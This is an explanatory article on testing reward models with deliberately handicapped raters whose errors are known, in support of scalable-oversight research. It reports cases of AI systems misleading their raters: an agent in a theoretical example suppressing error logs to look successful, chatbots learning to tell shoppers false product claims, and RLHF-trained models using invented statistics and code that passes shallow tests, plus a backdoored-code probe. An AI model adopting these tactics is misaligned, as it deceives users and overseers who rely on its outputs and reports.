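# Deliberately handicapped raters: testing reward models on label errors whose true answers are known

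## What a handicapped rater is and why researchers use one

A handicapped rater is a person or AI model that judges an AI system's outputs under a limit an experimenter has deliberately imposed. The experimenter may hide part of the evidence, allow too little time, or use a weaker model as the rater. A source without the limit, such as an expert with enough time or a full set of software tests, answers the same questions. The experimenter counts the rater as wrong wherever the two answers differ, which produces a complete list of the rater's errors. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, can use this list to study what a system learns from flawed judgments.

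Developers rely heavily on raters' judgments to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. An error that raters make often can therefore affect the finished system's behaviour. If the reward model were uncertain about the comparisons its raters got wrong, developers could reduce the effect of those errors by sending these cases to better judges or giving them less weight. Testing whether reward models are uncertain in such cases requires knowing where the raters went wrong.

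### How comparisons become scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Developers usually build one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, by taking a trained language model, removing its final output layer and adding a new layer that produces the score. They then link scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

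P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

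Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on reward differences. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B. The size of the correction also depends on a weight equal to one minus that probability, which is 0.18 for A and 0.82 for B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats this weight as a way of concentrating on hard examples, since it shrinks as the model grows confident. But a mistaken label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned also gets close to the maximum weight, and nothing in the formula separates a hard example from a mislabelled one.

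### Truth, label and prediction

The better answer, the rater's label and the reward model's prediction are easy to confuse. Suppose answer A to a programming question is terse and correct, while answer B comes with a friendly explanation but crashes on an empty list. A is better, but a hurried rater picks B, and that choice is the label. After training on many such labels, a reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.4. The difference works out to a 73% chance that the rater will pick B, not a 73% chance that B is the better answer.

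*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining the learned reward as an approximation to human preferences and treating the true reward as unobserved. Labels fall short of the truth because raters work under instructions, cultural assumptions and time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. Some disagreement involves no error, because two sensible people can prefer different poems. Experiments with handicapped raters therefore need tasks with one correct answer.

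The usual checks on a reward model don't test it against the true answers either. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing such models on comparisons held back from training, both for accuracy and for calibration, meaning that choices forecast at 73% should occur about 73% of the time. These tests are a good way to find out whether a model predicts its raters, but the held-back comparisons normally come from those same raters. A reward model that has learned their preference for friendly explanations will therefore predict that preference correctly on new pairs and pass.

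When raters cannot judge an output, some of their labels are wrong and the developer does not know which. The developer then has nothing to compare the reward model's uncertainty with, because a low-confidence prediction might mean that the rater made a mistake or that two answers are almost equally good. juan v, who began a project on overseeing AI systems in the MATS research training programme, makes the general point on the forum LessWrong that studying oversight directly on the tasks that matter is infeasible, because researchers could not tell whether the system had achieved its goals. Researchers who handicap a rater avoid this problem by choosing a task that someone else can still judge and not letting that person help the rater.

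### Sandwiching

The design grew out of a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). One of her examples was GPT-3, a language model that had been trained on a great deal of medical text but did not reliably give good medical advice. It would have more medical knowledge than laypeople who tried to train it to do better, but less than doctors. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people, and asked whether the less capable group could find a way to reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. In her other examples, people who cannot program improve a coding model, and people fluent in only one of two languages improve a translation model.

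One commenter on the post thought the problem was interesting because the experts must be "completely and totally absent from the training process", along with any data from them, and that many readers would miss this condition. Cotra agreed and wrote that she should have stressed it more. The same commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries across domains without major conceptual progress. Cotra thought the difficulty was still unknown, and that attempts to solve the problem might produce that progress. If the commenter is right, knowing where raters fail becomes more valuable, since nobody will soon have a general way to prevent those failures.

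The ban on expert data also applies to tests of reward-model uncertainty. If true labels leak into training, the reward model's uncertainty will differ from what a developer with only handicapped raters would see. A less obvious leak occurs when an experimenter tries ten uncertainty signals against the true labels and keeps the best, since that developer would have no true labels to compare them with. In a fair test, the experimenter chooses the signal before checking it against the true labels, or chooses it on one task and tests it on another.

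Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first careful trial of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a study conducted mostly at the AI company Anthropic. They described the full design as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to align the model until they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then evaluate the result, and the outer loop repeats the process with improved methods. The aim is to find a method that lets the non-experts succeed on the first attempt, without correction from the experts. The non-experts have no straightforward way to be certain that any given decision is right, and people would be in the same position with a more capable system.

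Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design in their own experiment. Participants could only talk to a fixed model and could not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The answer keys matter most here because they are a cheap and exact source of true labels. On one of the two tasks, multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU, five people answered 100 questions each. One of them scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the other four, and also beat the model. The researchers left that person out of the results because the design assumes that participants lack something the model has. Any handicap needs the same check, because a rater who overcomes it leaves few wrong labels to study.

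### Making the gap on purpose

Cotra's laypeople are less capable than doctors to begin with. A reader of her post suggested that it would be easier to take capable people and make them unable to do the task, by giving them too little time or withholding relevant facts. The reader added that this method leaves out tasks for which people lack the right concepts altogether. That doubt about realism applies to most of the experiments that followed.

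In July 2022 Samuel Bowman, the lead author of the Anthropic study, described a variant he called artificial sandwiching, in which a deliberately weakened language model replaces the human non-expert. Colleagues had kept asking him whether this would speed up his experiments, and he found it hard to give a decisive reason against it in any particular case. Setting up a study with human participants usually took several weeks, and each item took a participant tens of minutes of concentrated work. With a model in the human role, researchers could try a new method in a few hours. In one of his examples, a model with a short context, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once, would have to answer questions about a long document by cross-examining a second model able to read the whole thing.

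Bowman mainly worried that the two models might not be in conflict. If they are a smaller and a larger version of the same assistant, they differ only in capability, and the weaker one's best strategy is handing the task to the stronger one without any oversight. That strategy would be a poor one to use with a system whose aims might differ from those of its overseers. Experimenters can add a conflict, for instance by instructing the stronger model to argue for a wrong answer, but Bowman pointed out that this suits only openly adversarial methods such as debate. When a reader proposed a chess assistant that sometimes recommends a random move, Bowman replied that he could not tell whether learning from a noisy adviser was a problem specific to alignment.

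The worry is smaller, but still present, when testing reward-model uncertainty. A weak model that only labels outputs has no way to communicate with the stronger model, so it cannot defer to it. But if nothing has pushed the stronger model toward misleading outputs, the label gap (the cases where the handicapped rater's label differs from the true label) will consist mostly of cases that were hard to judge, with few wrong answers that training has shaped to look right.

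Experimenters can handicap a rater in three ways. They can withhold information, for example by showing the rater only a few passages of a document, and take the true label from someone who has read all of it. They can limit the rater's time and take the true label from people without the time limit. Or they can use a weaker model as the rater and take the true label from a stronger model, human experts or an automatic test. This last method overlaps with weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels.

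In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) handicapped the rater by using weaker models to judge whether stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles were correct. They chose these tasks so that they could check every verdict against test cases or a hidden solution. In one pairing, the stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. The checks also show whether the judge erred by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues argue that the difference matters for training, because the first error teaches the trained model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

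### The parts of a complete experiment

Both studies have a task, a handicapped rater and true labels, but their aim was to find out how to improve the rater's judgments, not to test a reward model's uncertainty. In an experiment on uncertainty, researchers leave the rater unaided, train a reward model on the rater's labels, compute an uncertainty score for each case, and compare those scores with the label gap.

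In the programming example, the experimenter would collect pairs of answers, have a hurried rater choose between them, and run the full test suite to find out which answer works. The experimenter trains the reward model on the rater's choices for some of the pairs, then computes the model's uncertainty on the remaining pairs, which the same rater has also labelled. Separate pairs are needed because a large model can memorise its training labels and assign high confidence to all of them. A second reward model trained on the true labels is a useful control. If it fails on the same pairs, the task may be too hard for a model of that size, and the rater's errors are not the whole explanation.

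The simplest uncertainty signal is a predicted preference near 50%. A pair at 52% counts as more uncertain than one at 82%. This signal requires no extra computation, and it measures how evenly raters are predicted to split.

Ensemble disagreement is the spread of scores among several reward models trained separately, for instance from different random starting points or on different samples of the labels. It tends to be large where the labels fit more than one way of scoring. Adding a constant to every score leaves a Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged, so two models can make the same prediction for every comparison but give different scores. The experimenter therefore has to put the scores on a common scale before measuring their spread, or measure the spread of the difference r(A) − r(B) instead. Some reward models also have an extra output trained to estimate how far off the score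 might be.

A common measure for the comparison is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. With 20 wrong labels and 80 right ones, there are 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one right label. If the wrong label has the higher uncertainty in 1,120 of them, the AUROC is 0.70. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 means the reward model's uncertainty tends to be lower where its rater was wrong, so developers who rely on the score are worse off than if they had no signal.

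AUROC does not depend on the threshold a developer chooses for flagging labels, which makes it convenient for comparing signals. For the same reason, a signal can have a high AUROC and still be tedious to use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a given threshold flags 60 of the wrong labels and 135 of the right ones. Those figures are consistent with an AUROC of about 0.8, but more than two-thirds of the flagged labels are right, and someone with better judgment than the rater would have to check all 195 to find the 60 errors.

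## Withholding information from the rater

An experimenter can handicap a rater by choosing a task whose correct answer depends on particular evidence, such as a long document or the state of a computer, and showing the rater only part of that evidence or none of it. The complete evidence supplies the true labels. The rater may be as skilled as anyone, because the handicap doesn't affect their ability.

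The rater must be unable to answer the questions from general knowledge, and people with all the evidence must agree on the answers. Researchers have repeatedly used a reading test called QuALITY, which meets both requirements well.

### Judging a story without reading it

QuALITY consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Its hard subset contains questions that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions from this subset that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. Both papers used questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg and kept only two options for each, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

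The judges, who act as the raters here, never saw the story, and general knowledge hardly helps with invented events. Before the judges heard any argument, Michael and colleagues asked them how likely each answer was. In 91% of debates, the judge's estimate was between 45% and 55%.

Judges then received help from experts who could read the story. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Experts could quote the story, and the software marked genuine quotations so judges could trust them. In Michael and colleagues' debates, each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, while the average story was 27,700 characters long. By the end of a debate between two people, the judge had seen about 3.5% of the story. Khan and colleagues limited the whole transcript to 900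 words.

| What the judge had | Michael and colleagues: human experts, human judges | Khan and colleagues: AI experts, human judges | Khan and colleagues: AI experts, AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | not measured | 60% | 48% |
| One expert (consultancy) | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing experts (debate) | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 92.5% (estimate) | at least 89% (earlier annotators) | 92.5% |

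The figures in the bottom row also show that the true labels are not fully reliable. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters who had read the stories rated about 10% of the official answers as fully arguable and another 3% as wrong or probably wrong. A judge who disagrees with a bad official answer is counted as mistaken, and the researchers attributed 13% of the judges' mistakes in debates between people to faulty questions. In a test of reward-model uncertainty, such cases would count toward the label gap even though the rater had done nothing wrong.

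An experimenter can also hide too much, as the top row shows. A judge who sees only the question and two answers is close to guessing, so nearly half the labels will be wrong, and the errors will have little pattern for a reward model to learn. Consultancy produces more systematic errors. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time, and Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the mistakes in consultancies to judges who failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They present consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, because one expert who knows more than the judge is trying to win the judge's approval.

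Judges had some idea of when they might be wrong. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. High confidence was less reliable in the earlier study, where judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. An ordinary preference label records only the choice, so a reward model would have to infer from the pattern of choices which kinds of case the judge was unsure about.

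### From hidden evidence to a wrong reward

Neither team trained a reward model on the judges' verdicts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what a reward model would learn from raters who see only part of what happened.

Let s be the full history of a task, and let G(s) be its return, the total reward over all the steps. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a log file. From o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each history that might lie behind the observation. The rater's estimate of the return is the average over those possibilities:

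Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all histories s

The rater then chooses between two observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with estimated returns in place of true ones:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[Ĝ(o) − Ĝ(o′)])

The number β measures how consistently the rater picks the option with the higher estimate. Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected G. With unlimited labels, it therefore learns G_obs(s) instead, which is the rater's estimate for whatever observation the history s produces. Training then looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues call this average J_obs and the average true return J.

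The rater can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Averaging over the histories that a policy produces gives the policy's own two errors, which appear in the following definitions:

- A policy shows **deceptive inflation**, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
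- A policy shows **overjustification**, relative to a reference policy, if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower J.

The main theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J (the best-looking policy) with one that maximizes J but not J_obs (the truly best policy). The best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one. This is because, for any policy, J_obs minus J equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference grows. That can only happen if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

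In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, gave the podcast host Daniel Filan a household example of each failure. A child who has to clean the house but wants to play can sweep the dirt under the sofa, which is deceptive inflation. The child can also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents notice the work. This is overjustification, because it slows the cleaning and interrupts the parents' television. Emmons said the definitions deliberately leave out what the AI system knows or intends. A policy that learns to hide dirt by trial and error meets the definition of deceptive inflation even if it never planned to deceive.

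Filan doubted that overjustification is much of a problem, since someone worried about an AI system's behaviour might be glad to be kept informed. Emmons agreed, saying he would not call it a new danger. He saw it as a trade-off between getting the task done and knowing how it is going, and accepted Filan's description of it as a drawback of being cautious.

The theorem assumes that labels are unlimited and that raters follow the choice formula exactly. Lang and colleagues call the second assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

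### The hidden error log

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs graphics-card drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a program that needs those drivers. The rater sees only the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

The agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 more for successfully installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, or 6 if it also hides the error. Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of −5. A rater who considers these equally likely estimates the return at −2.

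| Plan after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return as the rater estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best plan is to try CUDA and log any error, but RLHF selects a policy that hides errors because it looks better to the rater. A logged failure is worth −4 and looks like −4 to the rater, while a hidden failure is worth −5 but looks like −2. Half of the attempts fail and the rater overrates each hidden failure by 3 points, so the policy's overestimation error is 1.5. Logging failures gives an overestimation error of zero, so hiding them is deceptive inflation.

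A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive in this case. Honest logging looks best once the rater believes that a silent log means a hidden failure with a probability above 5/6. But suspicion causes a different error when CUDA rarely installs. Suppose it succeeds 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best plan is now to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, but the rater estimates that return as −4.4. Trying CUDA with honest logging has an expected return of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, because it shows the rater that no failure was hidden, an error called overjustification. Whenever CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the best plan.

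Lang and colleagues also ran the example on a computer, fitting a reward function to a simulated rater's choices. When the chance of success was 50%, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicted. This result confirms the mathematics, but a seven-state problem with a simulated rater is weak evidence about language models.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

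In an experiment with language models, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers and compared feedback given right after the conversation with feedback given once the shopper knew how the purchase had turned out. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose among three products or bought nothing. The chatbot could see a full table of product features, but the shopper could not.

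This set-up makes the true value of the advice easy to calculate. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. If the shopper buys a suitable product, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scores 1.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and supplied 10,000 comparisons per task as training labels. The researchers rescaled its satisfaction ratings to between −1 and 1. When the chatbot, Llama-2-7B, was trained with immediate feedback and a reward model, its average rating reached 0.97, but the true value of its advice fell to −0.71. It had learned to tell shoppers that products met requirements they did not meet. When the shopper learned part of the outcome before giving feedback, the average rating was only 0.41, but the true value rose to 0.18.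 Training without a reward model produced the same pattern, although the true value under immediate feedback fell less, to −0.51.

The rising ratings and falling value closely match deceptive inflation. The remedy worked even without very accurate simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues also tried simulating them with the small chatbot's own model, which did this less well than the large one, and the true value was still 0.12. They argue that the important condition is that the chatbot's advice cannot influence the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

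The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways, this time based on Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement (people who bought nothing received no new information). The first ratings hardly differed: 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with outcomes. Afterwards, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The true values were −0.16 for the first chatbot and 0.43 for the second. The regret rates, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, were 64% and 23%.

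Collecting both ratings from one person has an advantage over comparing novices with experts, because the two labels differ only in what that person knew. But the training labels came from a simulated shopper, not from these participants. Liang and colleagues also did not examine whether the reward model was uncertain about the conversations in which immediate ratings were misleading. Their data would suit this test well, since the same conversation can have one label from before the outcome and another from after it.

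### When the true reward can be recovered

Often nobody can show the rater the missing information. A developer who knows what the rater saw, and what the rater believed as a result, could instead try to infer the true return from the labels.

Suppose a rater is 90% sure that an installation succeeded after reading one log, and 40% sure after reading another. The rater's choices show that the first log has an estimated return 10 points higher. The two beliefs are 50 percentage points apart, so a success must be worth 20 points more than a failure. If the rater had been 50% sure after reading either log, the estimated returns would have been equal whatever a success was worth, and no number of comparisons would have revealed the difference in value between success and failure. Emmons told Filan that, in general, the learner needs feedback on mixtures of outcomes in different enough proportions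 to separate one outcome from another.

Lang and colleagues make this exact using two operations. **B** turns true returns into the rater's estimates, and **Γ** adds up the rewards of individual states into returns. The kernel of **B** is the set of changes to the return that leave every estimate the same. The image of **Γ** is the set of changes that could come from altering the rewards of states. The paper calls the intersection of these sets, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, the ambiguity. Unlimited labels determine the return up to the ambiguity and a constant, which does not affect the choice of policy. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the true return can be recovered.

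The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the labels determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater considers them equally likely, the rater makes the same choices when both are worth 10 as when success with errors switched off is worth 20 and success with errors logged is worth 0. Under the second set of rewards, with an even chance of success, hiding errors is worth 8 on average and logging them is worth −1.5. A reward model could therefore account perfectly for the rater's beliefs and fit every label, yet training on it could still lead the agent to hide errors.

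In the paper's other example, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on. By default the log records only NumPy failures, so a quiet success produces the same log as stopping after Python. Every other history produces a distinct log. The return from stopping after Python equals the return from installing Python and failing at NumPy, minus the return from failing at NumPy without Python, plus the return from stopping at once. The rater's choices reveal all three, up to the usual constant. Once the return from stopping after Python is known, the estimate for the shared log gives the return from a quiet success, which removes the ambiguity.

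Lang and colleagues tried both kinds of learning in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while learning that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. The second method failed in a version of the CUDA problem, where ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in one of its three successes, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

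The main obstacle to using this method is finding out what raters believe. The paper proves that small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small mistakes in the return, provided there is no ambiguity to begin with. But beliefs differ from person to person, and the paper acknowledges that nobody holds a belief about every detail of a complex system. Ambiguity also matters for uncertainty signals. If the reward models in an ensemble settle on different members of the ambiguous set, their disagreement could reveal the problem. But they might all settle on the same wrong member, for instance because they started from the same language model, and then their agreement would not be evidence that they were right.

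### How much the reward model sees

An experimenter who hides a story from the rater must also decide whether to give the reward model the full text or only the quotations the rater saw. The rater's task is the same either way, but the two experiments test different things.

A reward model given only what the rater saw cannot detect errors that depend on the missing evidence. If two cases look identical without the story, but the rater's label happens to be right in one and wrong in the other, the reward model gives both the same uncertainty. The pair counts as a tie and contributes 0.5 to the AUROC. Any result above 0.5 has to come from differences that were also visible to the rater, such as an argument with no quotations. This design can therefore show whether a reward model picks up outward signs that a case is hard to judge, but not whether it would detect a false claim about the story.

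Khan and colleagues used a scorer of this kind, but it was a prompted GPT-4-Turbo, not a model trained on judges' labels. The scorer had no access to the story and picked the most persuasive of up to 16 candidate arguments. In consultancies, choosing from more candidates helped experts defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and judges became less accurate. In debates, where an opponent could object, judges became more accurate. A scorer that lacks the same information as the rater can therefore make the rater's errors more common, depending on what else the rater hears.

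Lang and colleagues analyse the case where the reward model receives information that the rater lacks. Its input is the complete history, including the errors hidden from the log. With unlimited data, this extra information does not lead the reward model to discount labels that favour hidden failures. The rater's choices depend only on the log, so the most accurate prediction of those choices does too. In the first CUDA example, with β equal to 1, the rater prefers a hidden failure that looks like −2 to a logged failure that looks like −4 about 88% of the time, although the logged failure is the better outcome. A reward model that has learned the rater's choice probabilities exactly therefore predicts the wrong choice with 88% confidence, even though its input includes the hidden error.

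Real training sets are limited. If most labels are right, a reward model that sees the full story can fit them by predicting either the answer that fits the story or the answer that the rater will find convincing, and it may learn either rule or a mixture. Giving the reward model the evidence hidden from the rater is a way to find out which it learns. If its uncertainty still fails to mark the wrong labels, missing evidence cannot be the reason. If it succeeds, the result applies only to developers whose reward models also see more than their raters.

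Some developers may rely on raters who lack information the model had. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages the system read to produce it. A reward model has evidence these users lacked only if it receives those pages. Any report of a hidden-information experiment therefore needs to specify exactly which text the rater, the reward model and the model in training each received. A dispute over a later QuALITY experiment, in which Wen and colleagues limited their raters' time, centres on missing story text.

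## Limiting the rater's time

A rater with a time limit has all the evidence but cannot study it properly. The true labels come from people who do the same task without a limit, or from an automatic check. The handicap only works on tasks that people do well at their own pace but badly when rushed.

Raters often judge in a hurry. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that companies train and compare their models using ratings from anonymous users, who may spend about a minute on each. They gave people three or ten minutes in their experiment, to test whether RLHF makes a model's answers more accurate or only makes hurried people more likely to approve them.

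### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In the first task, a language model (Llama-2-7B) answered two-option questions from QuALITY and wrote an argument for each choice. Evaluators saw the question, the argument and the full passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Bowman and colleagues estimate that a QuALITY story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The true labels came from three to five people who read without a time limit.

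The second task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Another model (DeepSeek-Coder-7B) wrote a Python program for each problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether it was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem, of which there are 34 on average.

Thirty-five freelancers judged the QuALITY answers, all native English speakers and most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired more people for both tasks, but dropped those who cheated, worked carelessly or agreed blindly with the model. The evaluators judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

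The researchers ran RLHF twice on QuALITY, with a different reward model each time, and once on APPS, with an automatic reward. The model's correctness barely improved in any run, but approval rose in all three.

| Training run | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
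| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, automatic reward | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column gives the false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy cannot explain the increase. The overall error rate is harder to interpret because "not sure" answers counted as rejections, so some of the errors on correct outputs are abstentions. The false-positive rate doesn't have this problem, and after training it was well above 50% on QuALITY. Labels that are mostly wrong on one kind of case are especially dangerous because a reward model that learns them accurately will be confident in the wrong answer.

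Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject. Some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully selected passages. Similarly, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original model's program for that problem passed 58.3%, and its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

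Lack of effort does not explain the rise in evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY answers both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training). The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% in the first run, 76% in the second and 90% in the third), so the rise was not due to a few gullible people.

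Evaluators also rated their confidence on a five-step scale. After RLHF, they approved more wrong QuALITY answers with 100% confidence. For programs, wrong approvals increased mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the evaluators knew how hard the problems were. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these figures as true probabilities, because they designed the payment scheme to discourage evaluators from choosing 50%.

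A control run helps separate the effect of the time limit from the effect of training. The researchers repeated RLHF with the true labels as the reward, then had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than in the original run. On QuALITY, the model had learned to choose better answers but not to argue for them, and its weak explanations led many evaluators to say they were unsure. Evaluators had the same time limit in both runs, so the limit made them confidently wrong only when training had also made the outputs more convincing.

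### What the reward models learned from

The study used the timed ratings to measure the result of training, not to train any of the reward models. The QuALITY-specific reward model learned from judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected in their debate study, from judges who had no time limit but had not seen the story. The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. The study therefore shows what hurried people miss after RLHF. It does not test what a reward model learns from hurried people's ratings, or whether the model would be uncertain where those ratings were wrong.

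The APPS run came closest to training on hurried judgments. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitates a hurried programmer. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on simple tests and written an average of 2.4 per program. The rule therefore gives a reward of 1 to programs that pass the two simplest APPS tests for their problem and 0 to all others. The simplest tests are those that the original model's programs pass most often.

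The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the rule's verdicts, 0.49 with the true labels, and 0.63 with one another. The rule therefore predicts a hurried evaluator's verdicts almost as well as another hurried evaluator's verdicts do. But even the correlation between two evaluators is moderate, so many of an individual evaluator's errors follow no pattern that the others share.

The rule also makes only one kind of mistake, approving wrong programs, because a program that passes every test must pass the two simplest. People in a hurry sometimes reject correct programs too. An experimenter could still use the rule to label thousands of programs with little effort, train a reward model on those labels and check the model's uncertainty against the full tests. Wen and colleagues used the rule's pass-or-fail result directly as the reward, so their APPS run has no reward-model uncertainty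 to examine.

Wen and colleagues did test another kind of warning signal, a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Earlier researchers had used a probe to detect flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.993. On the RLHF-trained model, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even with the best of many settings. A signal that detects errors planted by an experimenter may therefore miss errors that arise during training, and the same could be true of reward-model uncertainty.

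### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues call the effect they found "unintended", because they had not designed the rewards to produce misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this description of the QuALITY runs. They reproduced the original code's simulated result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

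They traced this behaviour to missing text. During RLHF, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), although the average passage has about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o, another language model, judged that the shortened story did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. Because the model in training usually had no way to find the right answer and the reward models had no way to recognise it, almost the only way to earn more reward was to write arguments that sounded better.

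Chandna and colleagues regard the missing text as a pair of serious bugs and criticise the original paper for not mentioning it. An appendix to that paper does list the training inputs, and the story is not among them, but a reader could easily miss why this matters.

They then reran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full story and replaced Llama-2-7B, which could not take in texts of that length, with the newer Llama-3.1-8B. They also prompted the model to reason before answering and gave the reward model fuller instructions for judging the argument. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy ended above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment.

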